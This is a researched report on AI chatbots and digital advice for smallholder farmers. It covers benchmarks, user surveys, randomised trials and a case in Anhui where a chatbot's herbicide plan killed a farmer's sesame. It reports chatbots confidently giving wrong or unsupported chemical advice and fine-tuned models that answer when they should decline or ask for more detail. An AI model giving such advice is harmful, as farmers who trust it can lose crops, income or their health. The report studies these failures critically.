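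3ie's *Uptake and evaluation of innovative insurance-embedded credit for promoting resilience and livelihoods* (2025) reports a trial in Kenya's Machakos County that assigned farmers by lottery to an ordinary loan, an insured loan whose repayment fell automatically when rainfall was below the long-run average, or no loan. Farmers with the insured loan were more likely to use chemical fertiliser, and spent more on it, than those with the ordinary loan. 3ie concludes that the insurance also makes default less likely, but gives no repayment rates.

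The defenders are probably right that a well-run bundle is safer than the same loan without insurance or training, and the One Acre Fund trial is good evidence that such a bundle can raise incomes. But the insurance has to pay out when farmers need it. Insurance based on rainfall pays nothing if locusts eat the maize, and it may pay too little if rain fell at the weather station but not on the farm. A mismatch like this might explain the complaints in Ugenya, or the insurer may have failed to pay what it owed.

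Farmers can hardly check this themselves. DigiFarm includes the insurance premium in the loan fee, so a borrower may not know how much she paid for cover or what the policy's terms are. A regulator could ask each lender how much its farmers in a drought-hit district paid in premiums and how much the insurer paid out to them.

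## Chatbots built to advise farmers

The lenders in the previous section advise their borrowers. Other organisations have built chatbots that give farmers free advice, usually with no loan attached. Farmers who use these chatbots mostly like them, but in tests the underlying models left out much of what an expert would say and sometimes recommended a chemical or dose that no source supports. No completed trial shows whether a chatbot improves harvests, though older, simpler phone advice has raised them a little.

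### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Digital Green, a non-profit that had trained farmers with videos, launched Farmer.Chat in Kenya in October 2023 on Telegram. A year later it had answered more than 300,000 questions from about 15,000 users in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria, as Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues report in *Farmer.Chat* (2024). Of these users, 8,805 were in Kenya, and almost half of their questions were about dairy cows or chickens. Digital Green now claims over a million users, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*.

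Farmer.Chat is also one of five services that the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) helped to build in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation paid for the programme and the German development agency GIZ ran it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes what the teams built between late 2023 and early 2025. The company Viamo ran a telephone line that works on basic phones, and the charity Opportunity International built a WhatsApp bot with Safaricom's DigiFarm. The Indian company DeHaat led a service for women farmers and extension workers. In Bihar, a rice research institute led a team that offered an app and a phone line.

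All five services work in much the same way. Collis and colleagues give the example of a bean farmer in Kenya's Embu County who phones when the rains are late to ask, in Swahili, when she should plant. Software transcribes her question and translates it into English. Another program identifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and fetches a forecast. The system then finds a planting calendar in a library of vetted farming documents. A language model uses the calendar and the forecast to write an answer in English, which the software translates into Swahili and reads aloud. The farmer hears the answer five to eight seconds after she asked.

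Many of the services were slower than that. One team's users waited about four minutes on average before the team cut the delay by a factor of 25, to just below ten seconds.

The chatbots translate through English because most good farming manuals are in English. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues also found that their 2024 models gave worse answers when working directly in the farmer's language. Newer models can handle Swahili and Hindi directly, and Collis and colleagues expect single models to take over more of the steps.

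Searching vetted documents, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, is the main protection against invented advice. Most of the AIEP teams assembled dozens of sources, and some more than a hundred, largely manuals from research institutes and government agencies. Qualified staff had to check each one for errors and relevance. Farmer.Chat's library on Kenyan dairy farming includes a table of banned products. But the search can find the wrong document, and the language model can add something that the right document doesn't contain.

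### How errors add up

Each step can fail, and the failures compound. Suppose the software transcribes a question, translates it and answers it, and gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of questions. The search, the translation back and the synthetic speech bring the total to six steps. About 53% of questions would then get through without an error if each step were 90% reliable, and about 89% if each were 98% reliable.

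Errors are rarely independent, though. A bad phone line or an unusual accent may cause the same questions to fail at several steps. If three steps each handle 90% of questions correctly, the share that gets through all three could range from 70%, if no question fails twice, to 90%, if the same tenth of questions fails every time. A good language model can also often guess what a garbled sentence meant.

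Steps that work well separately can also work badly together. Digital Green and two partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and trained the best speech recognition model then available for Gikuyu, a language spoken by millions of Kenyans. Much of the meaning was lost when they ran its transcripts through translation software. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, and the translation models gave quite different results depending on which accent mark the transcript had over a *u* or an *i*. So a 90% score for translating clean text would not apply to text from a speech recogniser.

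Hindi has far better software, but it still made mistakes with farming words. One system mistook a farmer's pronunciation of "mushroom" for a similar Hindi word for mosquitoes and searched for advice about those. Leading translation models sometimes translated one spelling of "paddy" as "money". A farmer who asked about mushrooms will know that an answer about mosquitoes is wrong, but she may have no way to tell if the software confuses two vegetables or changes a dose while translating the answer back.

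### What users report

The survey firm 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 farmers, 38% of them women, about the AIEP services. Its main measure was the net promoter score. Farmers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a service, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. The AIEP services averaged 60, compared with 26 for digital farm services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar, and women gave higher scores than men. Farmers who would not recommend a service complained mainly that the information was incomplete or irrelevant. A third of farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so.

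The survey did not measure yields, and farmers' ratings cannot show whether the advice was correct. People who try a chatbot and give up are also less likely to appear in a survey of its users. Collis and colleagues acknowledge that respondents had more education than the average smallholder, with 30% reporting a university or similar degree. They call the results first evidence and call for follow-up trials.

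A later survey, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), came closer to testing what farmers did with the advice. Digital Green supplied the latest questions from 7,131 users and Farmer.Chat's replies. Interviewers phoned 450 randomly selected Kenyan users, reminded them of a question they had asked the chatbot, and asked what they had done about it. The interviewers could not see the chatbot's reply, so they could not lead farmers towards it. Analysts later compared the farmers' accounts with the replies.

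Two thirds of the farmers said they had taken a concrete action, such as choosing a crop or treating a pest. Of these actions, 49% matched the advice completely or partly. If the 49% refers only to farmers who acted, about a third of all respondents followed the advice even in part. Yet 96% said that Farmer.Chat had improved the way they farm, and the service's net promoter score was 63. Farmers' praise for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that they used its advice. Those who didn't follow it may have forgotten the reply, been unable to buy what it recommended, or had good reason to ignore it.

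Half of the AIEP users who had not acted on the advice said they lacked money or could not get the inputs. Accurate advice is of little use to a farmer who cannot afford the fertiliser it recommends. In the Kenyan survey, 79% of users had passed on advice from Farmer.Chat in the previous month, and about a third of those had told more than ten people. Both good and wrong answers therefore reach farmers without smartphones.

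### Testing answers against what experts know

Digital Green has also tested how much of an expert's answer a model gives. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), agronomists corrected answers to 11,966 questions from farmers. The researchers split the corrected answers into 110,723 separate facts, such as the amount of urea to apply to rice 21 days after transplanting. To score a model, they also split its answer into facts and compared the two lists. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that the model included, and precision is the share of the model's facts that also appear in the expert's answer.

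GPT-4o Mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, had a recall of 26.2% and a precision of 64.3%. An average expert answer contained about nine facts, so the model typically gave two or three of them. Fine-tuning, or further training, on the expert facts raised its recall to 50.3% but lowered its precision to 53.3%. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, rose from 37.2% to 51.8%, and the best fine-tuned model reached 56.7%. Four agronomists compared answers to 308 questions without knowing which model had written them, and they preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 65.9% of the time.

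At 53% precision, 47% of the statements did not match the expert's facts, but some of these may have been correct advice that the expert had not included. To look for dangerous mistakes, the researchers counted contradictions of the expert's facts in answers to 200 pesticide questions. The rate was 3.2% for the ordinary models and 1.4% for the fine-tuned system, or roughly six contradictions compared with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fine-tuned system also used a second model to rewrite the facts as a friendly answer with safety warnings. In each group, at most two errors were doses more than twice the recommended amount.

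Singh, Ganesh and colleagues accept the loss of precision because they consider a missing dose or safety warning more dangerous than a slightly inaccurate recommendation. In *KrishokChat*, a Bengali benchmark, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) instead judge wrong doses more likely than omissions to cause harm in the field. Both can be right, depending on the question. A farmer who hears only half of the advice on spacing maize loses little, and she can ask again. A farmer who gets the wrong dose of a toxic pesticide may poison herself or kill the crop, and a confident answer gives her no reason to ask again. It would make sense to require a model to be complete about spacing and cautious about pesticides, but a single average score cannot show whether it meets both requirements.

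KrishokChat contains 85,979 questions built from 284 government publications in Bangladesh. One set asks how to treat a pest, a disease or a soil problem, and an answer counts as correct only if it gives exactly the right chemical, dose and unit. Six models answered 346 of these questions, first without and then with the passage that contained the answer. A separate set of 323 questions tested whether models held back when they should not answer directly. They were supposed to decline 51 of these, such as requests for a chemical when nobody had confirmed the pest, and ask for a missing detail in the other 272.

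| Model | Correct treatment, question only | Correct treatment, with the source | Unsupported chemical advice, with the source | Declined or asked when it should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.6% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.7% | 54.1% | 4.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 49.8% | 7.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.3% | 41.3% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
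| KrishokChat-4B (fine-tuned) | 35.5% | 35.0% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

Because the marking was strict, the low scores for correct treatment exaggerate how bad the advice was. The unsupported chemical advice is more worrying, because the models had the right passage in front of them. A real service also has to find that passage, so it would probably do worse. At the lowest rate in the table, a service that answered 100,000 treatment questions a year would give about 4,000 answers with chemical advice its source did not support.

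Fine-tuning made the models worse at declining to answer or asking for more information when they should. The researchers' own fine-tuned model did either in only one of the 323 cases. They suspect that training on questions that always have an answer teaches a model to always answer, though they did not test this. A developer who fine-tunes a model to know more about farming should therefore test whether it still declines when it should.

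Whether some of these answers count as failures depends on what the service is for. Under KrishokChat's rules, questions about livestock, loans and subsidies are out of scope, so a model that gives good advice about a sick cow is marked as failing. Farmer.Chat's Kenyan users, by contrast, ask about dairy cows more than any other topic.

The models also did poorly on questions worded the way farmers write. On 350 questions from field interviews, Facebook groups and a farming website, the fine-tuned model gave unsupported numbers in 41% of its answers and Gemini-2.5-FL in 38%, though neither had a source passage to work from.

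AI models have improved a great deal since most of the models tested here came out, and the current best would probably score higher. Better models will not necessarily make up for a missing local manual or a question that omits the crop. The AIEP teams asked agronomists to rate several models' answers to the teams' own set of farming questions. The agronomists rated all the models highly and found no significant differences between them, but the set had only 114 questions, all in clean English. Collis and colleagues also found it hard to write questions with a single right answer, because the best advice depends on what the farmer grew before, how much fertiliser she has already used and what she can afford.

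### Which questions should go to a person?

*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali chatbot that refers farmers elsewhere or asks for more information when it cannot answer safely. Fixed rules, rather than the language model, determine when it does this. If a farmer asks about a highly dangerous pesticide such as paraquat, the system stops and gives her the number of a government farm helpline. If she mentions poisoning, it gives her the emergency number. If she asks what to spray without naming a crop, it asks which crop she means. If she uploads a photograph of a rice leaf but writes about potatoes, it withholds chemical advice until she chooses one of the two crops.

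After the model writes a draft, another program compares every dose in it with the retrieved documents and the official range, and deletes any sentence that fails this check. To test the program, the researchers inserted 118 wrong doses into correct answers. It caught 114 of them and deleted nothing from the 38 original answers.

The other checks also did well in testing. The system stopped all 30 of the farmers' treatment questions that named no crop and let the other 170 through. It caught all 85 high-risk requests in slang, indirect wording or Bengali written in Latin letters, while a version that recognised only formal spelling had caught one. With an ordinary search, the top five passages included one about another crop for 36.5% of 400 deliberately difficult questions. A filter removed every passage that named another crop on its list, but passages about crops missing from the list,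 such as carrots, still got through.

These tests are small, and the researchers wrote many of the difficult cases themselves. The system covers only six crop groups, and its dose check does not assess other kinds of advice. The researchers did not measure whether farmers made better decisions. Even so, fixed rules are inexpensive, and a regulator could test them without access to the model.

The harder decision is how many questions a chatbot should pass to a person. In *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify pesticide doses, disease diagnosis, food safety, eligibility for government schemes, extreme weather and decisions about buying inputs as high-risk. They propose that a model answer questions on these topics only when it has adequate evidence, and otherwise decline or hand over to a person. They have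 not tested the proposal. Pests, diseases and fertiliser are among the subjects farmers most often raise with Farmer.Chat, so this rule could send a large share of questions to human advisers.

Questions that a chatbot refers to a person need staff to answer them. Farmer.Chat's 8,805 Kenyan users asked about 225,500 questions in roughly its first year. If a fifth of those had gone to a person who spent ten minutes on each, the work would have taken about 7,500 hours, or about four full-time advisers. At that rate of one adviser for every 2,100 or so users, a service with a million users would need about 470. A referral also helps only if someone answers the phone. If no one does, the farmer may turn to an ordinary chatbot with none of these rules, which the next section covers.

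### What phone advice has done for harvests

Researchers have tested older forms of digital advice much more thoroughly than chatbots. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* reports over 15 randomised trials in eight countries and cites a pooled analysis that found digital advice raises yields overall. But some early services, including text messages in India and training videos in Burkina Faso, had limited effects.

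The gains are usually modest. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues cite a Kenyan programme of text-message reminders that raised sugarcane yields by 8%, at two US cents a message. Such reminders tell farmers when to do something they already know how to do, which leaves little room for error.

*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, which randomised the rollout of a phone-based advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in the eastern Indian state of Odisha. Farmers with access knew more about recommended practices and used them more. Their yields rose modestly and they were much less likely to lose a crop. The gains came mainly in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, where harvests rose by up to 9% and severe crop loss fell by up to 21%. Yield estimates from satellite images confirmed the main survey results,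 so farmers' wish to please the interviewers probably does not explain them.

Advice may therefore help smallholders most in the years when they have the least to fall back on. If so, a chatbot trial in a season of good weather could show little effect even if the chatbot is useful.

At least four randomised studies of generative AI advice for farmers are under way, and none has reported results. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Kenya's Nakuru County. Researchers help farmers in half of the villages install the app, then measure knowledge, farming practices, yields, income and food security over two seasons. The trial ends in March 2027. The researchers randomise whole villages, so farmers who share advice with their neighbours should not distort the comparison much.

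A second Farmer.Chat trial covers 317 villages and about 2,600 households in Ethiopia and runs until January 2028. Its plan, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate and colleagues, 2026), describes a test of whether training extension officers to use the app is enough or whether they also need to introduce farmers to it. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect a rise in farm revenue of about 21% or more. Earlier digital services mostly had smaller effects, so the chatbot could help as much as text messages do even if the trial finds no significant gain in revenue.

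*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes an ongoing trial that compares chatbots across 240 villages in northern Nigeria. One version recommends a fertiliser package and gives a single estimate of the return. Others also explain how much the return could vary with weather and prices. This matters to smallholders because fertiliser that pays off on average can still ruin a family in a dry year. Every farmer in the trial has access to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better than having none. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a smaller pilot in Kenya, which runs until January 2027 and prepares for a larger trial.

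### From a right answer to a better harvest

Farmers' satisfaction with a chatbot, the accuracy of its advice and their harvests can diverge. A farmer can judge whether a reply was quick, polite and clear, but she is poorly placed to judge whether it was right, because she did not already know the answer. Her harvest depends on whether she can act on the reply, and on rain, soil and prices.

By a rough calculation, about 24% of questions lead a farmer to carry out correct advice at least partly. This assumes that 73% of answers are right, as in the three-step example, and that two thirds of farmers act and half of those follow the advice at least partly, as the Kenyan survey suggests. A service could still be worth its small cost at that rate, but its developers could gain more by helping farmers get inputs than by raising the model's accuracy by a few points.

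*Beyond the model*, by Kpodo, Jagannath and other researchers connected with IFPRI, an international food policy institute, argues for testing at three levels: the model, the system and the process around it. To test the model, testers check its facts and reasoning. To test the system, they watch farmers use the service. One organisation found that users of its app tapped the labels next to the buttons for temperature, prices and language instead of the buttons themselves, a problem no accuracy score would have revealed. To test the process, they look at who is responsible for errors, how the organisation manages risk and when human experts step in.

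This division is sensible, but none of the three levels covers harvests or losses. To find out how a wrong answer affects a family, researchers would have to follow it up, for example by phoning farmers who were sent a reply later found to contain a wrong dose. Digital Green's records of questions and replies would make this possible.

### Who is left out

The AIEP programme aimed its services at farmers who read little and have few digital skills, according to Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global's *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (2025). The surveyed users were unusually well educated, and Farmer.Chat's were even more so. In the 2025 Kenyan survey, 51% of respondents had been to university or a polytechnic. Their median plot was one acre, so the service reaches smallholders, but mostly those who find reading easy. When 60 Decibels asked which features were useful,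 80% named typed search and 19% named voice.

Women made up 46% of Farmer.Chat's Kenyan users in 2024 but only 28% of those in the 2025 survey. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but how people find the service may explain part of the difference. In 2025, 42% of the women and 15% of the men had first heard of it through training, while 6% of the women and 32% of the men had found it on social media. If Farmer.Chat grows mainly through social media, it will probably add mostly men. Women who use it like it more than men do, with a net promoter score of 75 against 57.

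The first obstacle is access to a smartphone, which 50% of men and 42% of women in Kenya say they have. Mobile data is another, and several users complained that the app stopped working when they could not afford a data bundle. Farmer.Chat began on Telegram and later moved to its own Android app, which shows pictures and menus but needs a smartphone. The AIEP teams found telephone lines indispensable for reaching women, older people and others with little digital experience, but running a phone line as well as an app costs more. IFPRI's *The promise of digital farmer services* reports that farmers in Kenya are often unwilling to pay for digital services and that many providers there depend on governments and donors.

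Language also excludes some farmers. The AIEP services worked reasonably well in English, Swahili and Hindi, but not in Gikuyu or in Bhojpuri, which many people in Bihar speak. A Gikuyu speaker who knows little Swahili can phone the service and get a wrong answer or no usable one. If she hangs up and never calls again, a satisfaction survey will not include her. Kpodo and colleagues recommend that testers report reach, trust and ease of use separately for women and other groups, because a service can have good average results and still fail the people it was built for.

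## General-purpose chatbots as advisers: a lost sesame crop and a trial with Kenyan businesses

Many farmers ask general-purpose chatbots for advice, though these don't draw on a library of vetted farming manuals. In July 2026 a Chinese farmer lost about 25 acres of sesame to a herbicide that a chatbot app had recommended. Small tests suggest that these chatbots are weak on pesticides, though several of the tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed. The strongest evidence of harm comes from a randomised trial in Kenya, where business owners who were already struggling did nearly 10% worse after they got an AI adviser, though most of them were not farmers.

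### The sesame field in Chuzhou

For more than a year, Mr Wu, a 67-year-old farmer from Chuzhou in the eastern province of Anhui, had asked an AI app when to spray and fertilise. At first he half doubted the answers, but they worked well enough that he came to follow them completely. The newspaper 新快报 published his story on 1 August in *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a report by Lizhi News journalists who had read his conversations with the app.

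According to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* (2026), Wu asked about weeds in his rice on 10 July. He then asked how to clear weeds and insects from his sesame together, spraying by drone. The app gave him a full plan for spraying 100 mu (6.7 hectares) of sesame from the air with two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides. Wu sprayed the mixture over all 150 mu (10 hectares). By the next day both the weeds and the sesame were dying, and the sesame was dying faster.

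IT之家's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) puts the expected loss at about 150,000 yuan, a little over $20,000. When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, its reply named the fomesafen as the cause. Small print at the top of the chat warned that answers could be wrong, but Wu told the reporters he had never noticed it. He said a reminder in the answer itself would have made him careful.

The app's customer service staff said that the app had no knowledge base of its own and put its answers together from public web pages. They logged Wu's loss and promised to look for the page responsible. The reporters had heard nothing more when they published, and none of the later accounts mentions compensation. The app's maker apparently lost nothing, whereas a lender that also advises farmers loses money when their crops fail.

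### Why the plan killed the crop

Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds, and sesame is a broadleaf plant (TechRadar, *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*, 2026). Soybeans tolerate it. Agricultural technicians told the Lizhi reporters that farmers can use it in some other crops, but only by aiming it at the weeds, which a drone flying over a whole field cannot do. Haloxyfop, the other herbicide, kills grasses and spares broadleaf crops. A farmer could not have told from the plan that only one of the two suited sesame.

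Wu's question was also harder than he probably realised. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, surveyed weed control in China's sesame fields and found 86 weed species and only 15 herbicides in use. They describe broadleaf weeds as a general problem and blame it partly on a severe shortage of suitable products. An agronomist might well have told Wu that no spray would safely do everything he wanted, but the app gave him a complete plan.

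The drone made the mistake more expensive. With a backpack sprayer, Wu would have needed days to cover ten hectares and would have seen the first plots wilt before he reached the last. Testing the mixture on a single mu first would have limited his loss to about 1,000 yuan. The reporters learned what fomesafen does from a nearby pesticide shop, so Wu could have saved the crop by asking there before he sprayed.

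The herbicide can also harm later crops. *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, guidance from the agriculture department of Heilongjiang (黑龙江省农业农村厅), China's northernmost province, advises farmers not to plant maize, rice, rapeseed, potatoes or vegetables for a year on land that has had high doses of fomesafen. Chuzhou is much warmer, so the chemical should break down faster there, and Wu's dose is not public. But a household that relied on the same plot for its next food crop could lose that harvest too after following a single answer.

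### What one news story can show

The journalists read the chat log, and people who sell and use the chemical confirmed that it would kill sesame, so the cause seems reasonably clear. But nobody has published the dose or a test of the plants, and too strong a mixture could have contributed. The reports do not name the app, so outsiders cannot ask it the same question.

The case shows that a farmer can follow a chatbot's wrong answer without anyone checking it and lose the whole crop. It doesn't show how often this happens, because thousands of farmers may have had good advice from the same app, and others may have lost crops without a reporter hearing of it.

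Databases that collect such stories have the same gaps and can add errors. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, has a machine-written summary that gives 150 mu as 150 acres, six times the real area. Anyone who added up losses from these entries would repeat the error.

Wu is also not a smallholder in the usual sense, since his sesame alone covered five times the customary two-hectare limit. At the same value per mu, a two-hectare farm would have lost about 30,000 yuan, which might be all the family's crop income for the year.

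His trust in the app was understandable, given what he had seen of it. Suppose an app gives a disastrous answer to one spraying question in 200. A farmer who asks 50 such questions has a 78% chance of getting no disastrous answers, and would then reasonably conclude that the app is reliable. Farmers can learn from their own experience that an app often makes small errors, but that experience is a poor guide to whether it occasionally makes large ones.

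### How ordinary chatbots do on farm questions

For a 2023 article in *Nature Food*, Asaf Tzachor and colleagues asked two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about farming in Africa. *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), a summary from Tzachor's university, reports vague advice on pesticides against the fall armyworm, a major maize pest. For Nigerian cassava growers, ChatGPT recommended herbicides at the wrong time, which would have damaged the crop. These examples don't establish an error rate, and the models are long out of date, but the cassava mistake resembles Wu's. Tzachor also complained that nobody was accountable for the results of such advice.

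The closest test to the sesame case is *Battle of the Bots*, from GROW, a network of American weed scientists. Four of the scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and ExtensionBot, a non-profit chatbot that draws on university farm advice. They marked each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ChatGPT scored 60% of the possible points, and the others scored between 51% and 56%.

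On questions about herbicide labels, the three commercial chatbots scored 19% to 33%, so their average answer was fair at best. ExtensionBot scored 43%. Most answers were incomplete rather than false. All four chatbots correctly said that farmers can use the grass herbicide clethodim in alfalfa, but none told the user to read the label, and they left out points such as which grasses it does not kill. One scientist suspected that old labels still circulating online had made the chatbots' answers worse. Some answers changed when the testers asked again.

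Other answers were confident but wrong. When a tester asked whether the herbicide metribuzin would control pigweed resistant to another herbicide, atrazine, DeepSeek said yes, because metribuzin worked differently. But both chemicals attack the same process in the plant, so a weed that survives one may survive the other. A farmer who followed the answer could pay for a second spray that did nothing.

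The choice of chatbot matters too, and a farmer has little basis for choosing. In Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026), a vegetable adviser describes putting ten questions about growing cucumbers to eight chatbots and comparing the answers with the advice she would have given. Grok 3 and the free version of Gemini did relatively well, while others gave incomplete, unclear or potentially harmful answers for local conditions. She calls the test informal, and she was the only rater. The article also recommends a farm chatbot that Penn State launched in January 2026, so the university had some interest in the result.

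An Indian test found an even wider spread. In *Can AI Teach Farmers?*, Durgude asked four chatbots to draw up a crop calendar. The standard sowing date was 30 March, but ChatGPT gave 1 March, DeepSeek 15 March, Gemini 1 April and Julius, a data analysis tool, 15 April. A farmer could therefore have been told to sow a month early or two weeks late, depending on the chatbot. Durgude says DeepSeek came closest, but it was fifteen days off and Gemini only two, so the article's ratings deserve less weight than the dates. The article also does not name the crop.

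The chatbots' fertiliser advice also varied. Some recommended too much nitrogen and too little phosphorus and potassium, and they often did not say to apply fertiliser in several doses. Rain can wash away much of the nitrogen from a single large dose before the crop uses it.

These results contrast with those of a larger and more careful benchmark. *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026), from the Center for Digital Agriculture at the University of Illinois, describes how more than 20 agronomists reviewed nearly a thousand questions and answers and kept 416, which cover 31 crops. Three language models score each chatbot's answers against the approved ones. The project's director said that the leading models had a deep understanding of agronomy, but that real farmers' questions were more demanding.

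Both findings can be right. The Illinois questions come from American university publications, which are plentiful online and have probably been seen by the models. GROW's scientists wrote their own questions, some with deliberate mistakes, and marked answers down for leaving out conditions on a label. Models have also improved quickly, and today's best would presumably beat those that GROW tested. It is unclear whether they would do well on sesame in Anhui, where few products exist and less has been written. None of these tests measured what farmers did with the answers.

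### Correct advice that a woman cannot use

An answer can also be accurate but of little use to the person who asked. In *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about women farmers in India. All five answered that being a good farmer does not depend on gender. Several added encouragement, and GPT-4o often named relevant Indian organisations and lenders.

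The practical advice was weaker. When asked how to lighten women's work, three of the models mostly suggested hand weeders and basic seed planters rather than power weeders or motorised sprayers. The models also tended to describe land and inputs as available to women, without mentioning the obstacles to getting them. Among rural landowning households in India, women make up barely 14% of landowners and hold about 11% of the land. A woman whose land is titled in her husband's name may be unable to get the loan the chatbot recommended.

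The researchers recorded only each model's first reply, though a follow-up question might have led to better advice. They also gave no scores, and the models they used are now old. Their objection to hand tools is debatable, since a hand weeder may be all that a woman without savings can afford. A good adviser would ask what she could spend and whose land it was before recommending either tool.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

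None of this shows that chatbots leave people worse off. Wu might have lost his crop to a neighbour's bad tip, and a farmer who gets a mediocre answer might otherwise have had none. The Kenyan trial, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, did test this. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners through Meta advertisements that did not mention AI. The owners sold food or clothes, repaired phones, or ran other small firms, and 19% worked in agriculture. Their average age was 26, and just over half had finished college.

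The researchers chose 322 owners at random and gave them a WhatsApp number connected to GPT-4. The other 318 got links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization, which they seem to have ignored. Owners could ask the assistant any business question, and it replied with three to five numbered suggestions. They could then type a number to get more detail on that suggestion. The researchers had spent months on the assistant's instructions, which told it to give specific advice and avoid costly solutions. The researchers also warned owners that the assistant could be wrong and urged them to think carefully about which advice to follow.

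Access lasted about twelve weeks, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*. The owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in three surveys before they got access and four afterwards, and the researchers combined the figures into one index. About 97% completed every survey, so missing responses are a much smaller problem than in the Nigerian loan study, where interviewers reached only a few per cent of participants.

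On average the assistant made no detectable difference. Monthly profits afterwards were 25,987 shillings among owners who had it and 25,699 among those who did not. But owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without the assistant, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. These figures come from the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*; an earlier working paper by Otis and colleagues put the loss for the below-median group at about 8%.

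After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made, the loss among weaker businesses was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the gain among stronger ones was not. If profit fell by 10%, as the index did, someone who earned 8,000 shillings a month would lose 800 shillings.

### Why the weaker businesses lost

The two groups used the assistant in much the same way and got similar advice. They differed in what they did with it.

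| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of access on performance | nearly 10% worse | possibly over 15% better |
| Median messages sent to the assistant | 9 | 8 |
| Median pieces of advice received | 15 | 15 |
| Reported discounts or advertising, without the assistant | 41% | 55% |
| Reported discounts or advertising, with the assistant | 53% | 50% |

Otis and his co-authors give their explanation in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Every owner got a mix of generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising, and ideas that fitted the business. Weaker owners tended to act on the generic tips, which cost them money without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked the ideas that suited them. One began renting out gaming accessories in his internet café, and a car wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting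 customers. The researchers conclude that the difference came from the owners' judgment.

One of the conversations that Otis and colleagues published shows how generic advice can go wrong. A milk seller in the weaker half wrote that his supplier had raised prices and that he had lost customers when he raised his own. The assistant's suggestions included a free litre for anyone who bought ten. If, for example, he bought milk at 55 shillings a litre and sold it at 60, the eleven litres would cost him 605 shillings and bring in 600, a loss of 5 shillings on each such sale. The assistant also suggested other dairy products, and he tried selling yoghurt, but it failed.

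The idea that owners' judgment in choosing advice explains the loss is plausible but less certain than the loss itself. It rests on what owners wrote about changes to their businesses, and the researchers randomised access to the assistant, not which tips people followed. They also used surveys to test seven possible explanations they had chosen in advance, including better management and more innovation, but none held up after statistical correction.

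In those answers, stronger owners without the assistant reported discounts and advertising more often than weaker ones did, and the assistant only brought the weaker group up to about the same rate. Discounts therefore cannot be bad for every business, and the harm may have come from discounting on thin margins. The researchers divided owners by past revenue and profit, which reflect money as well as skill, so a weak business may have had a sensible owner who could not afford a failed experiment.

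### How far the trial applies to farming

The trial is causal evidence of harm because the assistant was assigned at random. A survey of satisfied users could not have shown this harm, and neither could an accuracy test, since the half of the sample that was harmed received much the same advice as the other half. The averages in the lending trials in Malawi and Nigeria could have hidden a harmed minority. In the Kenyan trial, the researchers looked for a harmed group and found one that made up half the sample.

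Expected harm, calculated earlier as the chance of an error multiplied by the loss, also depends on the chance that the user acts on the error. Suppose 5 of every 100 answers from a chatbot are bad. An experienced farmer follows one in five of the bad answers and loses 5,000 shillings each time. A less experienced farmer follows four in five and loses 20,000 each time because she must borrow to replant. The expected harm per answer is 50 shillings for the first farmer and 800 for the second.

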